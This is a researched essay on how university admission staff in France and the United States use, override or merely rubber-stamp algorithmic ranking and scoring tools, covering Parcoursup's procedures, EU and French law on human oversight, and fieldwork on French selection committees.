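# How university admission staff work around algorithmic systems: the evidence from fieldwork

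## Admission algorithms and the people who use them

When a university or college has more applicants than places, its staff must compare applicants to decide who gets in. Many staff now use software to do this, including formulas that turn school marks into a ranking, statistical models that estimate an applicant's chances, and programs that read transcripts or essays. An algorithm here is a fixed series of steps that a computer follows to turn an applicant's data into a number, a rank or a category.

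Institutions that use such software nearly always say that people make the decisions. Parcoursup, France's national platform for applications to higher education, reminded families in its slides for the 2026 season that a committee in each course, not the platform's algorithm, examines the files (Parcoursup, 2026). *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar arrangement at Virginia Tech, a public university in the United States, where AI helps score essays and trained admission staff make the final decision.

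Admission staff who have the final say may use an algorithmic tool in different ways. An officer might study a score, glance at it or never look at it. A committee might accept a computed ranking unchanged, or adjust the formula until the ranking looks right. Legal rules on human oversight require that someone be able to understand, check and overrule an automated system, and they are based on an assumption about how people use such systems.

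### What staff can see and change

How staff work with an algorithm depends heavily on its design. In France, the applicants to each degree course are ranked by a selection committee made up mostly of teachers. The committee works with a ranking that a computer calculates from weights the members set themselves, such as how much a physics mark counts relative to a teacher's comment. They can go back and change these weights, and little about the calculation is hidden from them.

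Staff have much less to adjust when a system only shows them a score. Lee and colleagues ran a field experiment at a highly selective US university, where a model trained on past admission decisions estimated each applicant's probability of admission. Officers saw the estimate beside the file as a number from 1 to 10. The university introduced the model after it stopped requiring standardized test scores, when applications were rising and reading time was short. Officers could use the number to decide which files to read first, or to catch a strong file that might otherwise get little attention. No score automatically admitted or eliminated an applicant, and officers decided how seriously to take it.

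Enrolment forecasts are further removed from the review of individual applications. Colleges want to know who will accept an offer, because an empty place costs money and an extra student needs housing. Managers use the estimates to decide whom to recruit, how many offers to make and how to distribute financial aid. The officer who reads applications may never see the forecast, even though it helped determine who applied.

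Another kind of system reads application documents automatically. In early examples described in a University of Southern California article from around 2023, Texas A&M University–Commerce and North Carolina State University used tools such as Sia to extract courses and transfer credits from transcripts. Essay scoring of the kind used at Virginia Tech is another example. Staff can always check the original document, but a wrongly extracted grade looks exactly like a correct one, so it gives them no reason to.

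### How Parcoursup works

Parcoursup has handled applications to French higher education since 2018. In 2026, by Parcoursup's count, 1,046,000 candidates confirmed at least one application, and they sent 14 million applications to courses outside the apprenticeship track. Selective courses, such as the preparatory classes for the elite schools, can refuse a candidate. Ordinary university degrees are officially non-selective. They can offer a place, offer it on condition that the student takes extra support, or put the candidate on a waiting list.

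The process starts with the candidate's file, which holds marks from the last two years of school, results from the early parts of the *baccalauréat* (the school-leaving exam), teachers' comments and a statement of motivation. The platform withholds the candidate's name, home address and age from most committees but leaves the school's name visible, according to *Mission flash sur Parcoursup* (Courbon and Gumbs, 2026), a rapid inquiry by two members of the National Assembly. Candidates do not rank their choices at this stage.

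Each course's selection committee then has to rank its candidates. In 2026 committees received the files on 7 April and had only until 20 May. Courbon and Gumbs cite the Lycée Montaigne in Bordeaux, which in 2018 received 2,935 files for 96 places in its scientific preparatory classes. At ten minutes a file, one person would need 489 hours to read them all.

For this reason the higher-education ministry (MESRI) offers committees an optional decision-aid tool. The ministry's March 2018 training slides, *L'examen des dossiers dans Parcoursup*, use a chemistry degree as an example. The committee chooses which subjects count and gives each a coefficient, separately for each type of *baccalauréat*. It converts the school's verbal judgements into values between 0 and 20. Someone reads the statements of motivation and enters a mark for each. The committee can also add bonus points for everyone in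 a given exam series. A last set of coefficients combines these components into a final mark for each candidate.

The weight given to each score can change which candidate ranks higher. Suppose one candidate has 16 out of 20 in science and 10 for the school's judgement, while another has 13 and 15. If science counts three times as much as the judgement, the first candidate ranks higher, with a weighted average of 14.5 to the other's 13.5. If the two count equally, the second ranks higher, with 14 to 13.

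Staff must give a final mark by hand to files that fit the formula badly, such as those from an unusual type of exam, and they can adjust the mark of any individual file. They then lock the settings, break ties and generate a ranking. Officially, this ranking is only a first draft. DRAIO des Hauts-de-France's *Parcoursup 2026* (2026), a regional guidance office's newsletter to local institutions, describes it as a basis for the committee's further work, and reserves for the committee the right to order the candidates and propose a ranking to the head of the institution. A committee's criteria, weights and calculations are together popularly known as its "local algorithm".

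The national call algorithm, Parcoursup's central program, then rearranges the committee's ranking to meet quotas before offers go out. The rector, who heads the regional education authority, sets a minimum share of scholarship holders (applicants who received a means-tested grant at secondary school). Oversubscribed non-selective courses also have a cap on candidates from outside the area, and the scholarship quota takes priority when a course cannot meet both.

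The Ministère de l'enseignement supérieur's *Document de présentation des algorithmes de Parcoursup* (2018) sets out the procedure exactly. For a course with only the scholarship quota, the program fills the call order from the top. For each place *k*, it counts the scholarship holders already above that place (*b*). If *b*/*k* is less than the required share *q*, it takes the highest-ranked remaining scholarship holder, if there is one. Otherwise it takes the highest-ranked remaining candidate of any kind. With a quota of 20% and a committee that ranked no scholarship holder near the top, scholarship holders land in places 1, 6, 11 and so on.

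No scholarship holder can lose a place this way. Other candidates can, but the drop is limited. Apart from rounding, someone the committee ranked at *r* ends up no lower than *r*/(1 − *q*), so if *q* is 0.2, the 80th candidate falls to 100th at worst. The quota applies to offers, not enrolments, because scholarship holders can decline.

Offers then go out in that order, day by day. In the 2018 version, staff could allow for refusals by setting a factor *f* above 1 for a course with capacity *C*, in effect making a small enrolment forecast by hand. If *A* offers were already accepted or awaiting an answer, the program sent *f* × *C* − *A* new ones. For a course with 100 places, a factor of 1.2 and 90 offers accepted or pending, it would send 30 more. In 2026 candidates had about two days to answer, after which the place passed to the next person on the list.

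French staff have a great deal of control over one ranking, but they can influence what the central program does to it afterwards only through the number of offers they allow.

### Holistic review

American colleges with selective admission mostly describe their method as holistic review, in which staff assess the whole file in context, without a fixed formula. In *Holistic Admissions*, Bastedo (2025) defines it more narrowly, as judging academic credentials in light of the opportunities an applicant had in the family, the school and the neighbourhood. For example, taking four advanced courses counts for more at a school that offers four than at one that offers twenty. Bastedo calls this an ideal type, and notes that some professional officers use the term more loosely, such as for considering every part of the application. Kenyon College in Ohio, which had about 8,500 applications a year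 and no AI in its process when USC interviewed one of its deans, had one person read the academic side of each file and another read the activities and recommendations. Holistic review makes the use of an algorithm harder to judge from outside, because colleges are putting together a class with several aims in mind and there is no correct answer against which to check an officer's decision to ignore a score.

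### Where discretion goes

Discretion is the freedom that rules and tools leave staff to judge cases themselves. The classic account is the political scientist Michael Lipsky's *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), which covers schools, police and welfare departments, lower courts and similar agencies. Lipsky called their front-line workers street-level bureaucrats. These workers deal with people directly, have wide latitude over benefits and penalties, and have too much to do. He argued that their decisions, their routines and the devices they invent to cope "effectively become the public policies they carry out". On this view, the welfare policy a claimant experiences depends on what the caseworker has time to do, whatever the legislature has written.

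*Admissions Officers as Street-Level Bureaucrats* (Byun and Bastedo, 2025) extends the idea to admission, drawing on 51 interviews. The idea fits well enough, since an officer with too many files for the time available develops habits, such as which page to open first and when to stop reading, and over a season those habits determine who gets a second look.

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) traces how computers took over decisions about Dutch student grants, which are related to admission but separate from it. Officials once had enormous leeway. They might give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes, and one department head who saw a student arrive by car concluded that the student could afford university. Computers arrived in the mid-1960s, at first to store data and print letters. Each automated step forced the office to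 standardize the step before it. By the early 1980s, officers could do little more than accept or reject the computer's proposed decision. After a new law in 1986, the office employed people to type in forms, and a person assessed a case only if the student objected.

Bovens and Zouridis concluded that discretion had passed to the system designers, lawyers and IT specialists who turned the law into code and had to decide what its vague terms meant. An administrative court rejected the way the designers had translated the rules on students' travel expenses into code.

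This applies to admission less than it might seem. Bovens and Zouridis limited their claim to large agencies that process thousands of cases under a legal framework, and they expected the change to come most easily where the law has an if/then form and the organization is centralized. The Parcoursup quotas fit that description, but the committees weigh a candidate's record and plans against the demands of a course, and each committee does so separately. France has also given much of the designer's job to front-line staff. Teachers who might once have judged each file now set the coefficients applied to all of them. Even within a committee, this power can be concentrated in one person. The DRAIO des Hauts-de-France tells institutions that only one user per course can have the right to configure the decision-aid tool, though that user is supposed to enter what the committee decided.

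*Technologies of Crime Prediction* (Brayne and Christin, 2020) draws on fieldwork in the American justice system, in a large urban police department and a midsized criminal court that had both adopted predictive tools. Advocates presented the tools as more objective than human judgement. Officers and legal professionals resented them, partly because they feared their own experience would lose its value and partly because the same technology let managers watch them. They resisted mainly by dragging their feet and obscuring data. Police officers were under more direct pressure to use the software, while legal professionals could ignore it without consequence. Brayne and Christin link this difference to the hierarchy and managerial oversight in each workplace.

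Brayne and Christin's main conclusion from their fieldwork in policing and criminal courts was that predictive tools displaced discretion to less visible, and so less accountable, parts of the organization. "Displaced discretion" is a useful term for admission too, because a committee that sets an algorithm's weights is judging thousands of applicants at once, and the individual files need not record its reasoning. But admission offices differ from police departments and courts, so observation is needed to establish whether the same thing happens there.

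### Practices to look for

Five practices would show staff doing something with a tool other than taking its output as given.

The simplest workaround is an override, in which an authorized person openly departs from the tool's recommendation or ranking, for example by admitting an applicant with a low displayed score or moving a candidate up after the committee has discussed the file. Overrides do not necessarily improve decisions. Lee and colleagues summarize two studies from outside admission with opposite results. In the child-welfare office of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers who used their own judgement reduced the racial gap in decisions to investigate from the 20% that the algorithm alone would have produced to 9%. After a bail reform in Kentucky, judges overrode the recommended default to impose harsher terms more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones.

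Staff can also change the formula. If they dislike the list it produces, they change a coefficient and run the calculation again. This alters the outcome for many people at once without anyone overruling a result. French committees can do this only within limits, because each course publishes the weights of its broad criteria in advance. Courbon and Gumbs give the example of 60% for academic results and 2% for activities and interests. The committee still sets the finer coefficients.

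A third possibility is to work outside the system, for example in a spreadsheet, which is not necessarily improper. The DRAIO des Hauts-de-France tells committees that don't use the decision-aid tool to export the candidates' data, and warns them not to rearrange the first six columns if they want to load the file back in. The spreadsheet becomes a workaround when staff use it informally to reach an outcome the official procedure would not have produced, or to avoid a required step.

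Selective reading is harder to see. Frouillou (2020), in *Parcoursup*, a lecture drawing on several research projects, reports that some French committees first use marks to sort files into three groups: strong candidates who may well go elsewhere, candidates the committee considers too weak, and those in between. The committee may then read the middle group's files more closely, with attention to letters and teachers' comments. This is a sensible use of time for a committee with thousands of files, but it also means that marks largely decide the outcome for the other two groups, whatever the candidates wrote.

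Finally, staff may refuse to rank candidates. French rules allow some non-selective courses to examine candidates without ranking them, and the Ministère de l'enseignement supérieur (MESRI) specified in 2018 that everyone who applied to such a course would get an offer on the first day. MESRI told committees that only courses with more candidates than places should rank them. A committee that refuses to rank candidates for an oversubscribed course withholds the only input the national call algorithm requires from it.

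The opposite failure is nominal review, in which a person officially reviews the tool's output but adds little or nothing to it. The Dutch grant officers of the early 1980s still formally assessed every application, but Bovens and Zouridis write that in practice they "merely pressed a button". Such review can also fail where it matters most. Lee and colleagues cite an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which human monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations.

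Nominal review is difficult to prove because an officer who reads a file for twenty minutes and agrees with the ranking leaves the same final result in the records as one who never opened the file.

### What ethnography can catch

In ethnography, a researcher spends weeks, months or years in a workplace, watching what people do, talking with them while they do it, and sometimes taking part. Sarah Brayne, for example, did research with the Los Angeles Police Department from 2013 to 2018, combining interviews, participant observation and rides in patrol cars, according to the Impact of Social Sciences Blog's *Book Review* (2020).

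Lipsky argued that to understand why an organization acts against its own rules, one has to know how its workers experience those rules and what other pressures they face. A policy document records what staff should do. A computer log can record that someone changed a coefficient and when, but usually not that a colleague had just complained about a favourite candidate's rank, or that the committee had tried two other settings and lost patience. An observer in the room can notice these things, and also which files nobody opens. Interviews can reveal some of this, but people describe their own routines selectively and may no longer think of a shortcut as a shortcut.

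The method has limits. One researcher can follow only a few committees, so a practice seen in one may be rare or universal. Committee members who know they are being watched may read applications more carefully than usual, which would make nominal review look less common than it is. Access also depends on the consent of the people being studied, and French selection committees deliberate in secret by law.

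## What the rules require of the human reviewer

To tell a proper review from a nominal one, an observer in an admission office could check whether the reviewer opened the file, knew the tool's weaknesses, had enough time, and was free to depart from the result. No law discussed here spells out all four conditions. European law covers more of them than American law does, though the most detailed European duties do not yet apply.

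### Decisions made solely by machine

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing someone a university place almost certainly has such effects. There are three exceptions, for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organization must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

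Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so it offers very little protection if a clerk who clicks "confirm" is enough to take a decision outside it. The EU's data protection authorities tried to close this gap in their joint *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2018). In their view, human involvement counts only if it is more than a token gesture and comes from someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. An admission officer could hardly consider all the relevant data without opening the applicant's file. But the guidelines are the authorities' interpretation, and a court may read the article differently.

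The leading judgment is *Case C‑634/21* (2023) of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. A lender refused a loan to a woman, known in the case as OQ, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her. The agency disclosed her score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

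The Court did not accept that this put SCHUFA outside Article 22. It held that producing a score is already an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the agency could avoid the rules by calling its score preparatory, and the bank could not explain a calculation it had never seen. The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it.

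A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023), a constitutional law blog, points out that the judgment depends heavily on one factual finding by the German court, that too low a score led banks to refuse the loan in almost all cases. The judgment therefore makes it legally important how often the person with the final say follows the score.

That statistic is harder to interpret in admission than in lending. A university that accepts 5% of its applicants will turn down nearly everyone with a low displayed score, even if its officers never look at the number. To show that officers draw strongly on a score, a researcher would need to know what they would have decided without it. SCHUFA and the bank were also separate organizations, while a university may both produce the score and make the decision. The judgment does not settle how far its reasoning applies to that arrangement.

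Article 22 may change. The European Commission has proposed a revision that EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, describes as a shift away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. A draft compromise among the member states dropped the change, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reported that the wider package was still in the legislative process on 1 July 2026.

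### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates the tool as well as the decision. It classifies AI systems as high-risk if they are intended to determine access or admission to educational institutions at any level. Universities may still use these systems, but the Act places extra duties on the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. A university that builds its own system could be both provider and deployer.

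Adding a human reviewer does not take a tool out of the high-risk class. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) base classification on the system's intended purpose, which a reviewer does not change. A provider also cannot avoid the rules by splitting a system into harmless-looking modules, because the Commission would assess the combination. The Commission acknowledges that the guidelines are not binding, since only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

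Exceptions cover systems that perform a narrow procedural task, improve finished human work, look for patterns in past decisions, or do preparatory work for an assessment. None applies if the system profiles people, meaning it automatically processes personal data to evaluate things such as their performance or behaviour.

In its draft examples for education, the European Commission treats software as high-risk if it evaluates applications, transcripts and test scores to determine eligibility. Software that only indexes, translates or extracts data from application documents counts as preparatory. A tool that sorts files into undergraduate and graduate applications and flags duplicates counts as procedural. A tool that reviews a committee's decisions afterwards can also qualify for an exception.

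On this reading, European universities could use transcript readers like those at Texas A&M University–Commerce without taking on any of the Act's oversight duties, even though the readers' errors are hard to spot. The model that Lee and colleagues studied would probably not be exempt, because estimating an applicant's chances from personal data looks much like profiling.

The EU AI Act may not cover the decision-aid tool in Parcoursup. Its preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people, and the tool seems to fit that description because it calculates a weighted average with coefficients chosen by teachers. The GDPR applies to the calculation either way.

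Under Article 14, the provider of a covered system must enable the people overseeing it to understand its capacities and limitations, notice when it behaves oddly and interpret its output correctly. They must be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular case. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

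An inspector could check much of this in an admission office. Officers should be able to name the kinds of applicant the model handles badly, and the software should let them record a decision that goes against the score without a manager's permission. Deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. These logs might show whether anyone opened a file, if the provider designed them to record it.

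Article 14 of the EU AI Act mostly concerns what reviewers are able to do, so an officer who could override any score but never does is not necessarily breaking it. The Act also sets no minimum reading time, so a complaint about workload would have to rest on its requirement that reviewers have "support". It does not require a second reader for admission decisions, although two people must generally verify a match from remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd, before anyone acts on it.

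None of these oversight duties binds universities yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for admission systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly. However, those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change, and this deadline may apply to many public universities.

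Providers and deployers already have a weaker duty to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy. Since the July amendment, they do not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. A university could meet this duty with a good training course and still have admissions officers who do not know how often the model is wrong.

### France: the committee and its secrets

France's 2018 law on student guidance and success, known as the ORE law, requires each course that receives applications to have a selection committee to review them. In a written answer to a member of parliament in January 2019, published in the Assemblée nationale's *Algorithmes « locaux » de Parcoursup*, the ministry said that the committee defines the criteria and method of examination and considers the candidate's previous learning and skills in relation to the course. In a second answer, from November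 2020, published in the Assemblée nationale's *Manque de transparence de Parcoursup*, the ministry stated that no application is examined by entirely automated means and that the tools are only decision aids.

Outsiders can do little to check that. French public bodies must normally publish the rules of the main algorithms they use for individual decisions. The ORE law treats this obligation as met for the local ranking procedures if candidates know they can ask for the criteria and for the academic reasons behind their own result. A refused candidate has one month to ask. The committee can withhold the rest, including its calculations, to keep its deliberations secret.

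The student union UNEF challenged this in court. In February 2019 an administrative court in Guadeloupe ordered the Université des Antilles to give its local algorithm to the union, but the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, overturned the order on 12 June 2019. The Conseil held that only candidates could obtain such information, and only about their own applications. UNEF then challenged the provision itself before the Constitutional Council, which rules on whether statutes comply with the constitution.

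On 3 April 2020 the Council upheld the secrecy, reasoning that it protects the independence of the teaching teams and the authority of their decisions. But it required each institution to publish, after the admission season, the criteria it used to examine applications and the extent to which it used algorithms, if necessary in a report, while respecting candidates' privacy. In 2026 Courbon and Gumbs still found the workings of the local tools insufficiently transparent.

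The Council did not consider the procedure fully automated, because institutions are free not to use algorithms and those that do cannot decide any application by algorithm alone. The committee, and then the head of the institution, must assess the merits of the applications.

What assessing the merits involves is less clear. On a strict reading, someone on the committee must look at every file before the list is final. On a looser one, the members have already assessed merit when they decide, for example, that physics counts double, and they need only approve the resulting ranking. The Council did not choose between the two, though the strict reading requires much more work. At ten minutes a file, a committee of five sharing the files equally would have needed about 98 hours per member, on top of any teaching, to read the 2018 applications to the Lycée Montaigne's scientific classes.

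A family can learn from the published report that a committee used the decision-aid tool and which criteria mattered, but probably not whether anybody read the file ranked 1,800th. Secrecy protects teachers from pressure, but it also shields any committee that barely looked at the files.

Individual appeals may not solve this problem, even though someone who asks for reasons forces the institution to produce some. Allouch, Espagno-Abadie and Archat (2024), in *Comment j'ai traîné mon université en justice*, studied such disputes through case law, mediation files and 80 interviews, half with candidates and parents and half with professionals. They found that families mostly wanted recognition of the candidate's own record and were less interested in challenging how the platforms work. Academics do warn one another in meetings to watch out for the administrative court. The threat of litigation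 gives a committee a good reason to keep its paperwork in order, which takes less work than reading more files.

### American promises

No general federal law in the United States gives applicants a right to human review of an algorithmic admission decision. Civil rights law forbids discrimination whether or not a computer is involved, but it doesn't prescribe how an admission officer should treat a score. Applicants instead have to rely on what institutions say about their own practices.

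These statements are usually about who decides. Virginia Tech promises that a human makes the final decision, and under the rule at the university Lee and colleagues studied, no score settles an application by itself. An outsider with access to the office could test either claim by finding out who entered the decision and whether the software had rejected anyone on its own. But an officer could keep both promises without reading past the first page of a file. To satisfy the four tests, a university would have to promise something more specific, such as that someone who knows the model's error rates will read every file in full.

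Applicants also can do little to hold a university to its word. FERPA, the federal law on student records, lets students inspect their education records, including any surviving admission notes, but only at an institution they have attended. Rejected applicants therefore cannot use it to see their files.

### Does requiring a human help?

All these rules and promises assume that a person reviewing an algorithm's output can catch its mistakes. Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), examined 41 policies of this kind and argued that the assumption is mostly false. The research he reviewed suggests that people are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong, and often defer to it when they shouldn't or override it for poor reasons. Such policies can then do harm by letting an agency adopt a faulty tool, point to the human reviewer as the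 safeguard, and blame that reviewer when something goes wrong.

An American criminal case, *State v. Loomis* (2016), illustrates the reasoning Green worries about. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score at sentencing, although the score's maker kept the method secret. Among other conditions, the court required that the score not determine the sentence and that judges receive written warnings about its limitations. The court thus relied partly on the judge's discretion to justify a tool that neither judge nor defendant could fully examine.

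The best reply to Green begins with evidence that people sometimes catch errors. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied call screening in the Allegheny County child-welfare office, where a technical fault had caused the system to display some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong. They had their own information about each case and were allowed to disagree with the system. The study covers one office outside admission, so it doesn't show that admission officers would do as well, but it suggests that oversight depends on working conditions that rules can influence.

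Reviewers may also be useful for reasons other than accuracy. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists several, such as giving reasons, taking responsibility and treating the affected person with dignity. A teacher who has to explain a refusal to an eighteen-year-old does something worthwhile even if the ranking stays the same. The paper also criticizes laws that add a human without making clear what that person is for.

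Green's objection seems strongest where having a human reviewer removes another protection. This can happen under Article 22, because a decision with real human involvement is no longer "solely" automated. The objection is weaker against the AI Act, because a reviewer does not lower a system's risk class and the provider must also meet separate requirements on data quality, testing and accuracy.

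Green proposes putting the burden on the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that its planned human oversight works. The public could then review the case and reject it. The AI Act requires part of this. Once its high-risk duties apply, public universities will have to assess a system's impact on fundamental rights before first using it and describe their human oversight measures, but they will not have to show that those measures work.

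## Fieldwork on French selection committees

French selection committees are a good place to look for real human review, because the same few teachers choose the weights, see the ranking and can still change it. Researchers have studied them since Parcoursup opened in 2018, but deliberations are secret and hard to observe directly, so much of the evidence comes from interviews, application files and the platform's own data. *Les portails d'affectation vers et dans l'enseignement supérieur* (Frouillou, 2025) still called the committees' work a "black box".

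Frouillou, a sociologist at Université Paris Nanterre, has co-written much of this research, beginning with two articles in 2019 and 2020 with Clément Pin and Agnès van Zanten. The articles follow the move to Parcoursup from an earlier platform, Admission Post-Bac (APB). Under APB, teachers on non-selective degrees did not rank applicants. If there were too many, the platform gave priority to some of them, partly by region, and then drew lots. The lottery affected only about 1% of candidates in 2017, but it got a lot of bad press, and the government replaced it with selection by school record. Teachers on these degrees now had to decide how to rank applicants, and the three researchers found that methods varied from one place to another.

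### Sorting before reading

Most courses rank their candidates with the help of a computer, according to Frouillou's 2020 lecture, which draws on that research. Staff sort the files on one numerical variable after another, and some committees also turn the motivation letters into scores. Some committees begin with the three-way sort by marks and then focus their close reading on the middling files. Frouillou doesn't say how many committees work this way, so the lecture is evidence that the practice exists but not that it is typical.

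Reading files in the middle of the ranking makes sense because that is where it can change who gets in. A course with 100 places may have to make offers far down its list, since its best candidates also have offers from elsewhere. Moving a top candidate from 10th to 30th makes no difference, because both ranks bring an early offer, nor does moving a weak candidate from 2,500th to 2,200th. Near the rank of the last person to get an offer, a few ranks can decide whether someone gets in.

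Committees are also short of time. In *Parcoursup ou la sélection par les algorithmes*, Tiberj (2021) estimates that reading the Lycée Montaigne's 2,935 files would take 489 hours. Tiberj, a political scientist who built a ranking formula for Sciences Po Bordeaux, offered the figure as an illustration and had not timed a university committee. Still, in the six weeks or so that committees had in 2026, one person reading files for 35 hours a week would finish fewer than 1,300 at ten minutes each. If a committee of five read only a middle third of the Montaigne files, each member's share would fall from 98 hours to about 33.

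Most courses receive fewer applications than that. In *Parcoursup*, a research review for the Institut français de l'éducation, Lauricella (2023) puts the average at around 1,000 per course, which would still take 167 hours to read.

Tiberj expected instead that committees would carefully read only the files at the top of the computed ranking. That pattern may fit a very selective school, where the last offer goes to someone near the top, better than a degree whose strongest applicants mostly go elsewhere. Either way, a committee exercises considerable discretion in choosing which part of the list to read closely, and it can make that choice without discussing any candidate.

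### What the letters are for

Even in the middle group, motivation letters seem to have a limited role. According to Frouillou, research up to 2020 showed that committees used them mainly to make fine distinctions between candidates of the same academic level. Parcoursup's ethics and scientific committee, an independent body that reports to the minister, observed something similar after the first season. AEF info's *Le Comité éthique et scientifique invite à réfléchir au redressement des notes* (2019) quotes its observation that letters had been "decisive" in separating some tied candidates. Selection committees had also kept some applicants who did not quite fit the profile but had written a particularly convincing letter. This is closer to an override, since the letter outweighed the rest of the file.

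Even a small weight can change a candidate's rank considerably when final marks are close together. Suppose the letter counts for 5% of the final mark, and one candidate gets 14 out of 20 for it while another gets 6. The letter then gives the first candidate a 0.4-point advantage in the final mark. If the final marks of 2,935 candidates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points, an extra 0.4 points lifts a candidate in the middle of the ranking by more than 200 places, but someone ranked about 20th by fewer than ten. A committee could therefore truthfully tell applicants that the letter hardly counts, even if some of those in the middle owed their place to it.

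Committees have reasons to be wary of letters. Lauricella mentions that their format varies between applicants and that nobody can be sure who wrote them. Applicants also get very unequal help from parents and teachers. In sociology applications to one university in the Paris region, the average plagiarism rate in the statements was 16% for applicants with a general *baccalauréat*, 20% for those with a technological one and 29% for those with a vocational one. Frouillou treats this rate as a rough indicator of how personal the statements were. The differences suggest that closer reading would not automatically help the applicants who do badly when a committee sorts by marks.

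### Applicants who change course

In 2022, 21% of Parcoursup candidates were students who wanted to change course. *Faire avec les normes de Parcoursup* (Valarcher, Bugeja-Bloch and colleagues, 2025) is a qualitative study of such applications to a university sociology degree. It argues that the platform's categories do not fit these students' histories. The form is organized around the school year, and applicants are expected to justify any break in their path. One applicant, whom Frouillou calls Shannen, did not know what to put in the box for other information about her schooling.

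Some applicants explain themselves in the free-text boxes in the standard part of the form and write less in the motivation statement. But committees choose their own reading order, so a member who goes straight from the marks to the statement can miss the explanation. Frouillou describes the committees' treatment of these files as quantitative and centred on marks. Committees took the separate form for students changing course as a sign that someone had advised the applicant, and gave less attention to what the applicant wrote about the change.

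According to Valarcher and colleagues, people changing course rank lower than new school leavers partly because applicants organize their files differently from how committees read them. A reading order that saves time on 18-year-olds' files, which mostly look alike, works badly when a file's important information is somewhere else. This can lower older students' ranking even if no one on the committee holds anything against them. Neither the coefficients nor the final ranking would reveal this effect.

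People changing course made up 64% of the students admitted to courses with fewer than 50 applications, but only 18% where there were more than 3,000. Frouillou links this to the time that small courses have for qualitative reading. That is plausible, but the figures alone can't establish it, because these applicants may also apply more often to less popular courses. Separating the two explanations would require comparing how large and small courses ranked similar applicants, including those who never got an offer.

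### Degrees that are officially open

Dirani and Piquée (2024), in *Analyse du processus d'admission en L1 dans les filières universitaires non sélectives*, used Parcoursup data to examine the roles of students, school teaching staff and selection committees in admission to the first year of non-selective degrees. For several disciplines, they also looked at how far the committees' rankings took account of the schools' written judgements. They drew on the results to question a procedure that rests on academic merit but is also supposed to include human intervention.

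Such data cover far more committees than anyone could visit, but they can't show how a judgement affected a ranking. Suppose candidates with warm comments rank higher. Committee members may have read the comments, entered them in the formula as numbers, or ignored them and relied on marks that favoured the same candidates. All three could produce the same correlation, but only the first involves someone considering an individual file.

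School staff give an opinion on each of a student's choices in a document called the *fiche Avenir*. Frouillou, Pin and van Zanten reported in 2020 that teachers mostly gave negative opinions when a choice seemed out of line with the student's level or previous track. They did this more when they had been less involved in the student's choice, which was often the case in schools with many working-class pupils. A university committee that reads these opinions carefully to learn more than the marks show may therefore be responding to how much guidance the school was able to give.

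SNESUP (2024), a lecturers' union that opposes the way Parcoursup works, goes further, saying that the number of applications has led committees to resort to automation on a massive scale and that marks now outweigh the qualitative parts of the file. Its article cites both Dirani and Piquée and the 2020 study, but it is a campaigning summary with no count of its own. It is better evidence of how some of the people who rank applicants see their work than of how common automation is.

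How much the ranking matters depends on how many people want to get in. Frouillou has also studied the introduction of Parcoursup at one university in the Paris region, with Fanny Bugeja-Bloch and Marie-Paule Couto. The project was designed to cover teaching teams, registry staff and enrolled students, but the results Frouillou presented in 2020 were mostly about applicants. A 2021 article by the same three researchers deals with changes in where people applied.

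In autumn 2018, everyone who enrolled in first-year psychology at Université Paris 8 had come through Parcoursup's main phase, compared with only 44% in sociology. The other sociology students had come through the complementary phase, in which candidates can apply for places that are still empty. A sociology committee with unfilled places may spend weeks ranking candidates, but its ranking mostly affects how long they wait for an offer. A careless ranking does much more harm in psychology, where a low rank can mean no offer at all.

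Registry staff are worth studying more closely. Lauricella notes that administrators sit on some committees alongside the teachers. Whoever prepares the data may also have to decide practical matters before the teachers see a list, such as how to handle a transcript with half its marks missing. They might regard this as clerical work, but it can affect a candidate's rank as much as changing a coefficient.

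### Who can change the formula

Setting coefficients in the decision-aid tool takes no particular skill in statistics or computing, according to Tiberj, and the Parcoursup team offers training sessions and guides. The tool generally works with raw marks, though committees can also download a candidate's rank in each subject, the size of the class, its average and its highest and lowest marks. But a course that wants to rank candidates by how far they stand above their classmates, as Sciences Po Bordeaux chose to do, needs someone who can write code and has the time.

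Committees with the same legal powers can therefore differ greatly in what they can do in practice. If one member can program, the committee can consider whether 15 out of 20 from a strict teacher should count for more than 16 from a generous one, and test the effect of adjusting the marks. Other committees can decide how much weight the marks carry but can't make such adjustments. The programmer may also become the only member who fully understands the result, which makes it hard for colleagues to check their work.

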